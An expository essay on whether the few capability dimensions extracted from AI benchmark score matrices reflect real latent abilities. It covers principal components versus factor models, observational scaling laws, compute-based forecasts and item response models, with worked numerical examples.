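# Predictive success of low-dimensional capability models as evidence for latent abilities

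## Benchmark scores, latent variables and the question of what they show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Companies and researchers use many benchmarks to compare AI models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 benchmark results in the release of one language model, Qwen3.5, and 43 in the release of another, Kimi K2.5. The results overlap heavily. For example, models that do well at competition mathematics also tend to do well at repairing software. A few numbers per model, calculated from its known scores, often suffice to predict its unmeasured ones.

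People disagree about what those few numbers stand for. They may measure real abilities of AI systems, each of which affects performance on many tasks. Or they may only summarize a table of scores, in which case their success at prediction shows only that many of the scores were redundant. Psychologists have faced the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained the correlations among mental tests by one general factor. Most of the vocabulary used in the debate comes from psychology.

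### Scores and the score matrix

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the system has to predict, a standard dataset partly held out for evaluation, a metric that turns the answers into a number, and a public ranking. For a language model, the problem is usually a set of questions, and the number is the percentage it gets right. They compare this to a psychological test, with the AI model as test-taker. If the questions are a fair sample and the model has not seen them in training, researchers can use the score to estimate roughly how the model would do on more questions of the same sort. Claims about the model's general ability in mathematics or reasoning require further assumptions.

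A score matrix is a table of many models' scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The columns can also be single questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Real score matrices have many empty cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled one with 84 rows and 133 columns, but only 23.3% of its cells contain scores. Those scores come from developers' announcements and independent leaderboards, and the testing conditions vary. Changing only the testing software can move a score by more than five points.

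Correlation measures how closely two columns move together from model to model. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. If all or nearly all pairs of columns correlate positively, the table shows a positive manifold. Language models' scores show this pattern. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites an average correlation between tasks of 0.56 from Burnell and colleagues, who studied 29 models, and of 0.73 from Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591.

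### One number per model

Here is an invented score matrix with four models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Arithmetic | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 70 |
| D | 85 | 55 | 75 |

Now give model A the number 1, B the number 2, C the number 4 and D the number 5. Every score in the table follows from one rule:

score = benchmark's starting level + (benchmark's loading × model's number)

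The starting levels are 10 for arithmetic, 5 for coding and 50 for history. A loading is the weight that sets how strongly a benchmark score depends on the model's number, and the loadings are 15, 10 and 5. Raising the number by one therefore adds 15 points in arithmetic but only 5 in history. Model C's number is 4, so its coding score is 5 + 10 × 4 = 45. Any two columns of this table have a correlation of exactly 1 because both increase linearly with the same number.

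A capability dimension is one of the few numbers per model that a statistical procedure extracts from a score matrix. The word "capability" is only a label here, with no assumption about what the number stands for.

Suppose a fifth model, E, has taken only the coding test and scored 35. Since 35 = 5 + 10 × 3, its number must be 3, so we can predict that it will score 55 in arithmetic and 65 in history. Methods for real data use several known scores, allow more than one number per model, and replace the straight line with a curve so that no prediction exceeds 100%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two numbers per model and first stretch the ends of the percentage scale, where a point is harder to gain.

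For four models and three benchmarks, the rule replaces twelve scores with ten numbers, one per model and two per benchmark, which saves little. The saving grows quickly with the size of the table. A table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells, but the rule needs only 350 numbers. Real scores never fit the rule exactly, so researchers report how much of the variance, the spread of scores among models, a given number of dimensions can reproduce.

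The numbers assigned to each model are also not unique. Doubling every model's number and halving every loading gives the same predicted scores. Two numbers per model allow more freedom, because they can be mixed into new pairs in infinitely many ways and the loadings adjusted to keep every predicted score the same.

### Components and factors

There are two different ways to arrive at a number like the one above, and people often confuse them. One is to calculate a principal component, a weighted sum of the observed scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. For the invented table, the calculation starts with each score's distance from its column average (55 for arithmetic, 35 for coding, 65 for history). It multiplies the arithmetic distance by 3, the coding distance by 2 and the history distance by 1, then adds the results. Model A gets 3 × (−30) + 2 × (−20)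 + 1 × (−10) = −140, B gets −70, C gets 70 and D gets 140. Dividing these by 70 and adding 3 gives the original numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. No other weights of the same overall size spread the four models further apart.

This calculation uses only the data in the table. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, calls principal components analysis a data reduction technique and says that a component depends on the scores in the same uninteresting way as a total depends on the items in it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, build their capability dimensions from principal components and state explicitly that these are functions of observed scores.

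The other way is to posit a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model brings in to account for the observed scores. In a factor model each score is the effect of a few latent variables, called factors, plus an error specific to that score. Kearns writes it as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one AI model's scores, f its positions on the factors, L the table of loadings and e the list of errors. In the standard version the errors average out to zero and have no correlation with the factors or with one another. That has a consequence which researchers can check. Among AI models with the same position on every factor, a high score in coding should carry no information about the score in arithmetic, because the factors have already accounted for everything the two benchmarks share. Psychometricians call this local independence.

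The arrow of dependence therefore runs in opposite directions:

- Principal component: scores in arithmetic, coding and history → component
- Factor model: factor → scores in arithmetic, coding and history

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates the two directions with thermometers and economic indexes. If several mediocre thermometers all read higher in one room than in another, the temperature causes the readings. An economic index also moves together with the figures that go into it, but those figures determine the index. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give socioeconomic status as another example of an index. A pay rise increases someone's status, not the other way round.

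The difference between a component and a factor is clearest when a score contains an error. Suppose a marking program rejects ten points' worth of model C's coding answers over a quirk of formatting. C's component is a weighted sum of its scores, so it drops by about 0.3 on the scale from 1 to 5 if the weights and averages stay the same. In a factor model, C's true position may still be 4, with the missing ten points in the error term for coding. A researcher's estimate of that position will probably fall too, since in practice people also estimate factors from weighted sums. But only the factor estimate can be wrong in this sense, because the component doesn't estimate an underlying position. Kearns describes principal components analysis as the factor model with the error set to zero, apart from a technical condition on the weights.

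The same data can fit both pictures because both procedures rely only on how the columns vary together, which doesn't show what causes what. The invented table contains no error, so the component and the factor agree exactly, and the twelve scores cannot show whether the factor produced them or only summarises them. The same holds for item response models, which give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's position on one or more latent variables and the properties of the question, usually through an S-shaped logistic curve. *Formative and Reflective Models* argues that the Rasch model, the simplest of these, captures association and so cannot distinguish a latent variable that causes the answers from a composite of the answers.

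Borsboom and colleagues defend a realist reading of latent variables, but they conclude that a good fit does not entail that a latent variable exists. They cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors and a model that sorts people into six distinct types can imply exactly the same averages, variances and correlations. They also cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the experimenter entered the results as if they were test answers. These data fit the Rasch model perfectly.

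A good set of components doesn't guarantee a good factor model either. Personality researchers had long found five principal components, the "Big Five", in their questionnaires. As Borsboom recounts, when McCrae and colleagues tested a model in which five factors cause the answers, the data did not support it, even though the questionnaires had been built around the five components.

### Five kinds of prediction

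The claim that capability dimensions "predict performance" can mean very different things. The five kinds of prediction below run from weakest to strongest, where a stronger prediction is one that could more easily have failed.

1. *Hidden-cell prediction.* A researcher covers up some scores in a known table and recovers them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do this with a median error of 4.6 points, so half of their predictions land closer than that. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a harsher version, which leaves between one and fifteen scores of a model visible and hides the others.
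2. *New-question prediction.* The target is a model's answer to a question that played no part in working out its capability dimensions. The forecaster needs some idea of how hard the question is, from other models' answers or from a description of the question itself.
3. *New-benchmark prediction.* The target is a whole benchmark that contributed nothing to the dimensions. Some models' scores on it are known, the researcher fits a curve from the dimensions to those scores, and the curve then gives the scores of the remaining models. An observational scaling law is such a curve: it predicts performance on a target task from capability dimensions extracted from published benchmark scores.
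4. *Stronger-model prediction.* The researcher fits on weaker models and forecasts stronger ones, so the curve has to hold beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Ruan and colleagues fitted on 47 models and tested on 30 that had taken more computation to train.
5. *Published forecast.* The prediction is public before the models exist, or at least before their release. Ruan and colleagues put their fitted curves on record in May 2024 and compared them that September with 20 newer models.

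One test can combine several of these. For example, researchers might use weaker models and benchmarks without agent tasks to predict a strong model's score as a software agent. This prediction covers both a new benchmark and a stronger model.

The published forecast ranks highest because nobody can tune the method to an answer that does not exist yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted scores for 27 models, using for each one only a table that predates its release and five of the model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. This is harder than predicting randomly hidden cells, but it is still hidden-cell prediction with a date limit, because the scores of all 27 models were available while the researchers were choosing their method.

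For any kind of prediction, an error of four or five points is only impressive if a cruder guess would have done much worse. On a benchmark where all models score between 80 and 90, guessing the average score for every model does almost as well.

### Realism and instrumentalism

In the philosophy of science, "realism" is a general attitude to theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) describes it as recommending belief in both the observable and the unobservable things that the best theories describe, such as electrons and the tracks they leave. Realism about capability dimensions is the much narrower view that these dimensions correspond to latent abilities, and one can believe in electrons without holding it. A latent ability is a real property of an AI system that causes its performance on many tasks. Instrumentalism is the view that the dimensions are useful summaries,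 and that one can accept their success without believing in latent abilities. Both views have a strong and a modest form.

- *Strong realism:* each capability dimension corresponds to one latent ability. Every system in the table has that ability to some degree, and within each system it causes performance on the tasks that load on the dimension.
- *Modest realism:* at least some capability dimensions roughly track latent abilities. Systems really differ in these abilities, and the differences cause differences in scores across many tasks. The fitted equations may be false in detail, and how an ability works inside any single system is left open.
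- *Modest instrumentalism:* predictive success is evidence that the scores compress well and of nothing further. Latent abilities may exist or may not, and someone can rely on the dimensions for every forecast without an opinion on the matter.
- *Strong instrumentalism:* a capability dimension is a calculation on scores, and there is no latent ability for it to match or miss.

Borsboom and colleagues draw two distinctions that separate the two forms of realism. First, one can believe in an entity while regarding current theories of it as idealized and, taken literally, false. Second, a latent variable may explain why one test-taker does better than another without causing anything within a single test-taker. Weinberger disputed the second distinction in 2015, arguing that a latent variable that is a cause at all must be a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*,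 Borsboom (2015) grants that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind such models are. If Weinberger is right, modest realists must accept more of the strong position than they would like.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers a still weaker "realism", on which a capability is just the corresponding behaviour. He points out that a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another. This view therefore leaves no capability to act as a cause, so by the definitions above it is instrumentalism.

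People who hold either of the two modest positions can run the same software and publish the same forecasts. They disagree about whether the success of those forecasts is a reason to believe in latent abilities. The answer depends on inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would.

A separate dispute in the psychometric literature concerns what researchers commit themselves to by using a factor model. Borsboom and colleagues hold that they commit themselves to the existence of the latent variable. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, reports a milder view from Hood, who holds that researchers need only believe that evidence could in principle justify a hypothesis about something unobservable. Peterson himself thinks they can do without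 even that belief. Resolving this dispute would settle what users of the method must believe to be consistent, but not whether those beliefs are true.

None of the four positions is about whether AI systems understand or think. A latent ability in a language model could be like lung capacity, a real property that affects how people do in rowing, running and swimming but involves no thought. A system might also understand a good deal even if the one or two numbers extracted from its scores correspond to nothing in it. The names researchers give their dimensions make this easier to forget because, as Freiesleben warns, people who read "reasoning" in a report on a language model tend to interpret it as they would for a human being.

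"Capability" also has more than one meaning. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses it for latent factors that cause differences in test performance, which is the realist's notion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a weaker definition from Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Nobody in this debate doubts that AI models have capabilities in that weaker sense. But even if a language model is capable of both long division and answering questions in Persian, it remains open whether any one property of the model is responsible for both.

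## Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues developed observational scaling laws to avoid a problem with an older forecasting method, which predicts a language model's performance from the amount of computation used to train it. They also use that method as their baseline.

### Forecasts from training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable weights and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

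A compute scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts performance from this number. In its simplest form,

log(error) ≈ slope × log(compute) + intercept

If the slope is −0.1, using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), relationships of this kind have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and many developers and investors plan around them. The report also warns that they are empirical regularities and may break down at levels of compute nobody has tried.

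For benchmark accuracy, which has to stay between 0 and 1, researchers such as Owen pass the line through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

accuracy ≈ σ(slope × log(compute) + intercept)

This function turns −4, −2, 0 and 2 into 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The same increase in the input therefore raises accuracy a little when accuracy is near zero and much more when it is near 50%.

The slope and intercept differ between model families. A family is a set of models that one developer trains by much the same recipe at several sizes, and some recipes produce far more capable models from the same compute. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the largest BLOOM model took 17 times as much compute as Microsoft's Phi-2 but scores 31% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 58% for Phi-2. Fitting a separate curve for each family accounts for these differences but leaves only three to five models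 per curve. The developers of GPT-4 and other proprietary models don't publish the compute.

Benchmark scores are available for nearly every model. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with capability dimensions extracted from the scores, so that they could fit one curve to models from all families.

### From standard scores to a prediction

The method starts with a matrix of models' scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used eight: MMLU for general knowledge, ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, GSM8K for mathematical word problems, HumanEval for programming, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and XWinograd for multilingual ability. They estimated the missing scores, less than 1% of the total, from the rest of the matrix.

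Next they extract three principal components, which serve as the capability dimensions. Write S for a model's list of three numbers and B for its score on one standard benchmark, measured from the average. The assumption is that

B ≈ γ · S

where γ is the benchmark's list of three loadings. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". With principal components the same loadings also work in reverse, so S comes straight from the model's eight scores. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage over estimating a latent variable for each family, because it makes the analysis more robust.

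The third step links the dimensions to the target task. The assumption is that

σ⁻¹(accuracy on the target) ≈ β · S + α

Here σ⁻¹ undoes the logistic function, β is a list of three weights and α is an intercept. The weights and the intercept belong to the task and are the same for every model family. (Ruan and colleagues state these equations for error rates and fit them to accuracies, which only changes some signs.)

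For the actual fit they allow a little extra freedom at the bottom of the curve:

accuracy ≈ (1 − h) + h × σ(β · S + α)

The number h lies between 0.8 and 1. With h = 0.9, for instance, even the weakest model gets 10%, as it might by guessing. In most of their experiments the best value was 1, which makes the formula a plain logistic curve. They fit β, α and h to the known target scores of weaker models, then predict a stronger model's target score by putting its S into the formula.

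In an invented example, a task has two dimensions with weights of 1.2 and 0.5, and an intercept of −1. A weak model at position (0.4, 0.2) gets 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.42, and σ(−0.42) is 0.40. A stronger model at (1.8, 0.6) gets 2.16 + 0.30 − 1 = 1.46, and σ(1.46) is 0.81. If researchers had fitted the weights on models like the first, the 0.81 would be a prediction about the second.

The fitting step is the easiest to overlook. Researchers have to run a fair number of models on the target task to estimate β and α, and some of those models have to score above chance. The method can therefore predict a new model's score on a task that other models have already taken, but not on one that no model has attempted.

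### Compute as a unit of measurement

Compute comes back in one further assumption:

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

θ and ν each contain three numbers, which differ between families. Within a family, each dimension should be linear in the logarithm of compute, and families should differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into S. If this holds, substituting it into the equation for the target task gives the ordinary compute scaling law for each family. Ruan and colleagues found that a straight line explains more than 90% of the variance in the first component within each comparable family. The fit is looser for the second and third components.

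No prediction from benchmark scores depends on this assumption. It does let Ruan and colleagues express β · S + α in more familiar units. They ask how much compute a model from a reference family, usually Llama-2, would need in order to match a given model on the target task. For the reference family they fit a line

β · S + α = w × log(compute) + b

and then solve it for compute:

log(equivalent compute) = (β · S + α − b) / w

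Their formula for multiplying two-digit numbers makes a good example, because they published all of its coefficients. In terms of standard scores between 0 and 1, β · S + α comes to

1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-C + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

Phi-2's scores give 0.94, so the predicted accuracy is 72%. For this task, w is 2.22 and b is −4.45, with logarithms to base 10 and compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The equivalent compute is therefore 10^((0.94 + 4.45)/2.22), or about 268 units, compared with the roughly 23 used to train Phi-2. On this task, Phi-2 performs like a Llama-2 model with about twelve times its compute. This is partly because Phi-2 was trained on text generated by other language models, and the 23 units exclude the compute used to generate that text. Llama-2-70B comes out at 816 units, close to its real 840, as expected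 for a member of the reference family. The data include only three Llama-2 models, so the scale is based on a line fitted to three points.

### Tests on larger models

The main data set has 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the standard scores, and the first three together account for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues call these three general, reasoning and programming capability, based on which benchmarks weigh most in each.

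The compute used to train Llama-2-7B was the cutoff between the 47 models used for fitting and the 30 higher-compute models used for testing. Everything learned from data, including the components, came from the 47. This is a sound design, but models trained with more compute aren't always stronger. BLOOM, which scores 31% on MMLU, is in the test group, while Phi-2, which scores 58%, is in the fitting group. For some of the test models, the curve didn't have to extrapolate beyond the range of scores in the fitting group.

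Ruan and colleagues first tried to predict performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called "emergent" in 2022 because small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. If these jumps were real, the results of weak models should not predict them. With the usual compute limit, predicting the arithmetic tasks was trivial because so many of the models used for fitting were already near 100%. Ruan and colleagues therefore fitted only on models with less than a quarter of that limit. They also removed GSM8K from the standard scores to make the prediction harder.

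On all four tasks, the components predicted the larger models' performance with much lower mean squared error than training compute or model size did. The curves were also smooth. A steep logistic curve looks like a jump when only five models are spread over several orders of magnitude, but with dozens of models the points in between become visible. The predictions were less accurate on a further task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols. The components still predicted performance better than compute did, but the larger models didn't follow the predicted curve exactly. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the standard benchmarks don't cover the skill this task needs.

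They also moved the cutoff between the two groups, and tried splitting the models by accuracy on the target task instead of by compute. In seven of eight such comparisons on the "emergent" tasks, predictions from three components had much lower errors overall than predictions from the compute measures.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of the margin in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Using 38 models and six newer benchmarks, they fitted their predictions on older models and tested them on newer ones. For each target benchmark, they recalculated the first component without it. The root mean square error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from this component, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, did nearly as well as the component, with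 an error of 8.0 points.

Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores better than compute does, but compute pooled across families is a weak baseline, since the differences between families are the reason for the new method. When Ruan and colleagues tried compute within a single family, the results were erratic. The OPT and Qwen1.5 families each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a bad one on another. Compute predicted an average over the BIG-Bench Hard tasks reasonably well, even across families, perhaps because averaging removes noise. A plain average of the eight standard scores would have been a stronger baseline than compute. The first component is close to such an average, and Ruan and colleagues got their most reliable predictions from three components, so the second and third probably helped.

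The fitted weights are harder to take seriously than the predictions. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the multilingual benchmark XWinograd has a weight of 34.27, HumanEval has 20.39 and Winogrande has −7.96. Taken literally, these weights imply that a model should get worse at subtraction as it improves at resolving English pronouns, which Winogrande tests, and much better as it improves at XWinograd. This is not a plausible account of how language models subtract. Scores on the standard benchmarks rise and fall together, so quite different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well. The formula may still predict subtraction scores well, so good predictions don't show that the weights reflect abilities, even when the weights look more plausible.

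### Agents

That more plausible case is agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many rounds of action, for example by running commands on a computer. Ruan and colleagues predicted models' overall results on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, from their scores on standard benchmarks. The models were instruction-tuned and included proprietary ones whose training compute was unknown, so there was no compute baseline.

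The claim that simple question-and-answer benchmarks predict what GPT-4 can do as an agent rests on an experiment in which Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of performers. These were GPT-4 and Claude-2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the best models used for fitting were more than ten points weaker. But a curve can pass near one or two points by luck, especially when it has five adjustable parameters (three weights, α and h) and there are, by Zeng and Papailiopoulos' count, 22 models in all. When Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on only 80% of the AgentBench models, it somewhat underestimated the rest, though it got the trend right.

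They also conclude from the weights that programming ability drives agent performance. HumanEval has the largest weight on both collections, at 2.63 and 3.36, but the other weights differ widely between the two. MMLU has a weight of 2.34 on AgentBench and −0.10 on AgentBoard, while GSM8K has −0.42 and 2.28. Programming may well matter for agents, since many of their tasks involve code, but the regression is weak evidence for this, for the same reason that the subtraction formula is weak evidence about pronouns.

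Agent scores raise a further difficulty because they depend heavily on the software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files. It solved about 33%, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. A method that gives each model one position and each task one curve can correctly predict at most one of these scores. Its predictions hold only for a fixed way of running the test, and on agent tasks the choice of software can matter as much as the choice of model.

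### The forecasts on record

Ruan and colleagues had some freedom in designing their analysis. For example, they chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. That is why it matters that they published their formulas in May 2024, before the September check on newer models. That check covered 20 models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model of its day.

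The predictions for the new models held up well on the four "emergent" tasks but were mixed on GSM8K. Ruan and colleagues had three formulas for GSM8K: one for models that answer directly, one for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working first, and one for self-consistency, which takes the most common of five worked answers. They describe the forecasts as reasonable overall but admit that those for direct answers were "a bit off". Even for direct answers, the components predicted performance better than compute did.

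These are good results, with two qualifications. First, the formulas were published without a margin of error that would count as failure, so Ruan and colleagues had to judge whether a forecast was "reasonable" after seeing the results. Second, the forecasts depended on each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks. In May 2024, nobody had predicted any score for Llama-3.1-405B. The formulas could predict its score on unscrambling words only from its standard benchmark scores, which were not available until the model existed. In a revision that July, Ruan and colleagues clarified that their predictions come from standard benchmark scores and not from compute.

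The 20 new models were all base models, so this check didn't test the agent formulas. Ruan and colleagues also reported a test on three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. The components again predicted performance better than compute did. However, they fitted these curves afresh, on models with known scores, after choosing benchmarks where some existing open models already did better than chance. They left out IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, because too few models had made meaningful progress on it. The result supports the method on new benchmarks, but it doesn't test a published forecast.

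### Models that nobody has trained yet

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model wants to know its scores in advance, and so can't use a method that starts from them. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted the approach to this case. They keep the idea of a few numbers per model, which they call skills, but calculate them from the model's size and its amount of training text:

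skill = family's efficiency + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

Each skill has its own coefficients a, b and c, which are the same for every model family. Only the efficiency term varies between families, and one tested model from a family is enough to estimate it. Each benchmark's predicted score is a weighted sum of the skills, passed through an S-shaped curve for that benchmark. Parameters and tokens enter separately because some skills may depend more on one than on the other, which a formula based on compute alone can't express.

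Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each test family, they gave the method only the smallest model's results and had it predict those of the larger models. They compared the method with a version in which each benchmark has its own "skill", so that nothing ties the benchmarks together. The version with a few shared skills had similar or lower errors. Assuming a few dimensions therefore did not harm predictions about unseen models and sometimes improved them, which one could not conclude just from finding that a few components reproduce existing scores.

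Predictive success doesn't establish that the shared skills exist, because a method with fewer numbers to estimate is less likely to fit noise whether or not they do. Polo and colleagues rotated the solution to make it easier to read, then named their three skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following by what they call subjective interpretation. The method usually needs at least one tested model from the family, and for agent tasks they had to drop the family-specific term to avoid overfitting.

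Pimpale and colleagues went further and tried to predict the best scores of a given date without knowing which models would achieve them. They compared direct forecasts with forecasts in two steps, first from compute or date to an overall measure of the model, then from that measure to the benchmark. These are the errors for leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
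|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step reduced the error in both columns. Using Elo reduced it in one column but greatly increased it in the other. The data include few leading models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy, so differences of one or two points mean little.

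They then made dated forecasts for agents, using Elo because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to compute the principal component. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple software around the model and 87% with the best available software. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%. The accuracy of these forecasts bears on the general idea of one overall scale for language models, but hardly on principal components, which the forecasts did not use.

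### Newer models

All of Ruan and colleagues' tests used models released before September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the models that use much more computation to reason before answering. Pimpale and colleagues, whose own fits rest almost entirely on the earlier kind of model, say that the shift to reasoning models could invalidate their predictions. Ruan and colleagues list increased computation at answer time among the things their work does not cover.

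The eight benchmarks are also dated. The larger models of 2024 already scored close to the ceiling on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Once every model scores near the top of a benchmark, it can't separate them, and a component built from such benchmarks stops rising too. Using the method today requires repeating the analysis with harder benchmarks and checking again whether a few components are enough.

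Compute has become a weaker baseline since 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted logistic compute curves to leading models, many of them proprietary. Accuracy rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but showed no pattern on the hardest MATH problems or on a mock mathematics competition. If compute no longer predicts leading models' mathematics scores, outperforming compute as a predictor of those scores proves less than it did then.

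Other researchers have improved the compute approach itself. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with benchmarks on which a family's small models score zero, which leaves no trend to fit a curve to. It tests the models with different amounts of help, fits one curve to compute and help together, and uses that curve to predict the largest models' scores without help. This addresses the same problem that the "emergent" tasks pose, but within one model family and without capability dimensions.

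Other methods have predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the components in some tests. Kearns reports better predictions on unseen benchmarks from a model that allows for measurement error and treats size separately. Zeng and Papailiopoulos get better results on a sparse table of public scores, but they consider observational scaling laws better for forecasting from weaker models alone.

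The most accurate predictor in this group, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is a neural network trained on the records of other models' training runs. It predicts a model's later accuracy on 66 tasks from the model's accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data. Its task is easier in one respect, because it uses data from part of the training run it is predicting, and the comparison didn't include Ruan and colleagues' method. But it forecasts performance on many tasks, across families, without using any capability dimensions.

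## Item response models

An observational scaling law predicts a model's average score on a benchmark, but not whether it will get a particular question right, since many different sets of correct answers give the same average. Item response models work with answers to individual questions. Psychometricians developed them for human examinations, and AI researchers now fit them to score matrices in which each column is a single question. Because their equations include a quantity called "ability", they appear to provide the evidence that a realist about latent abilities needs.

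### One question, one curve

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives every AI model an ability θ and every question a difficulty b. If P is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are P/(1 − P), and the Rasch model sets their logarithm equal to the gap between ability and difficulty:

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

Solving for P gives

P = σ(θ − b)

where σ is the logistic function from the scaling laws. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

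Under this equation, the difference between two AI models' log odds of answering the same question correctly is θ₁ − θ₂, because the difficulty cancels out. A model with three times another's odds on one question must therefore have three times its odds on every question. Data often contradict this prediction. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) rejected it on all eight benchmarks they studied in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

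The two-parameter model relaxes the assumption by giving each question a discrimination a, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a model has an ability of 1.2 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5, the model's chance of success is σ(1.5 × (1.2 − 0.5)) = σ(1.05), or about 74%. The chance would be 67% if the discrimination were 1, and 89% if it were 3.

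When questions differ in discrimination, which of two questions is harder can depend on the model's ability. Suppose a second question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5. The model with ability 1.2 has a 65% chance of answering it correctly, lower than its chance on the first question. A model with ability −1 has a 38% chance on the second question and only 10% on the first, so the first is harder for that model.

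A third parameter, c, can allow for guessing: P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)). On a multiple-choice question with four options, c might be 0.25, and the 74% becomes 81%.

Multidimensional models give each AI model several abilities. In the most common form, they add up:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Here d is the question's overall difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are its loadings. Ruan and colleagues use essentially the same formula for a target task. Psychometricians call this form compensatory because a high value on one ability can make up for a low value on the other. In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own difficulty and the chances multiply:

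P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model has abilities of 2 and −1, all difficulties are zero and both loadings are 1. The compensatory formula puts the probability of a correct answer at σ(1), or 73%, while the noncompensatory formula puts it at 88% × 27%, or about 24%.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers, because neither can be observed directly. They choose the values that make the observed table most probable. In the Rasch model, this means that the predicted probabilities of a correct answer must add up, for each AI model, to the number of questions it got right and, for each question, to the number of AI models that got it right. A computer can start from a guess, raise the estimated ability of any AI model that did better than predicted, raise the estimated difficulty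 of any question that fewer AI models solved than predicted, and repeat until the totals agree.

In the Rasch model, estimated ability depends only on the number of right answers, so two AI systems that each get 60 of the same 100 questions right receive the same estimate, even if they got different questions right. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the question's discrimination. Once the questions' properties are fixed, estimated ability is therefore a function of a weighted sum of the answers, much like a principal component. Unlike principal component analysis, an item response model also specifies how the probability of a right answer depends on ability.

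As with other capability dimensions, the scale is arbitrary, so researchers fix a zero point and a unit by convention.

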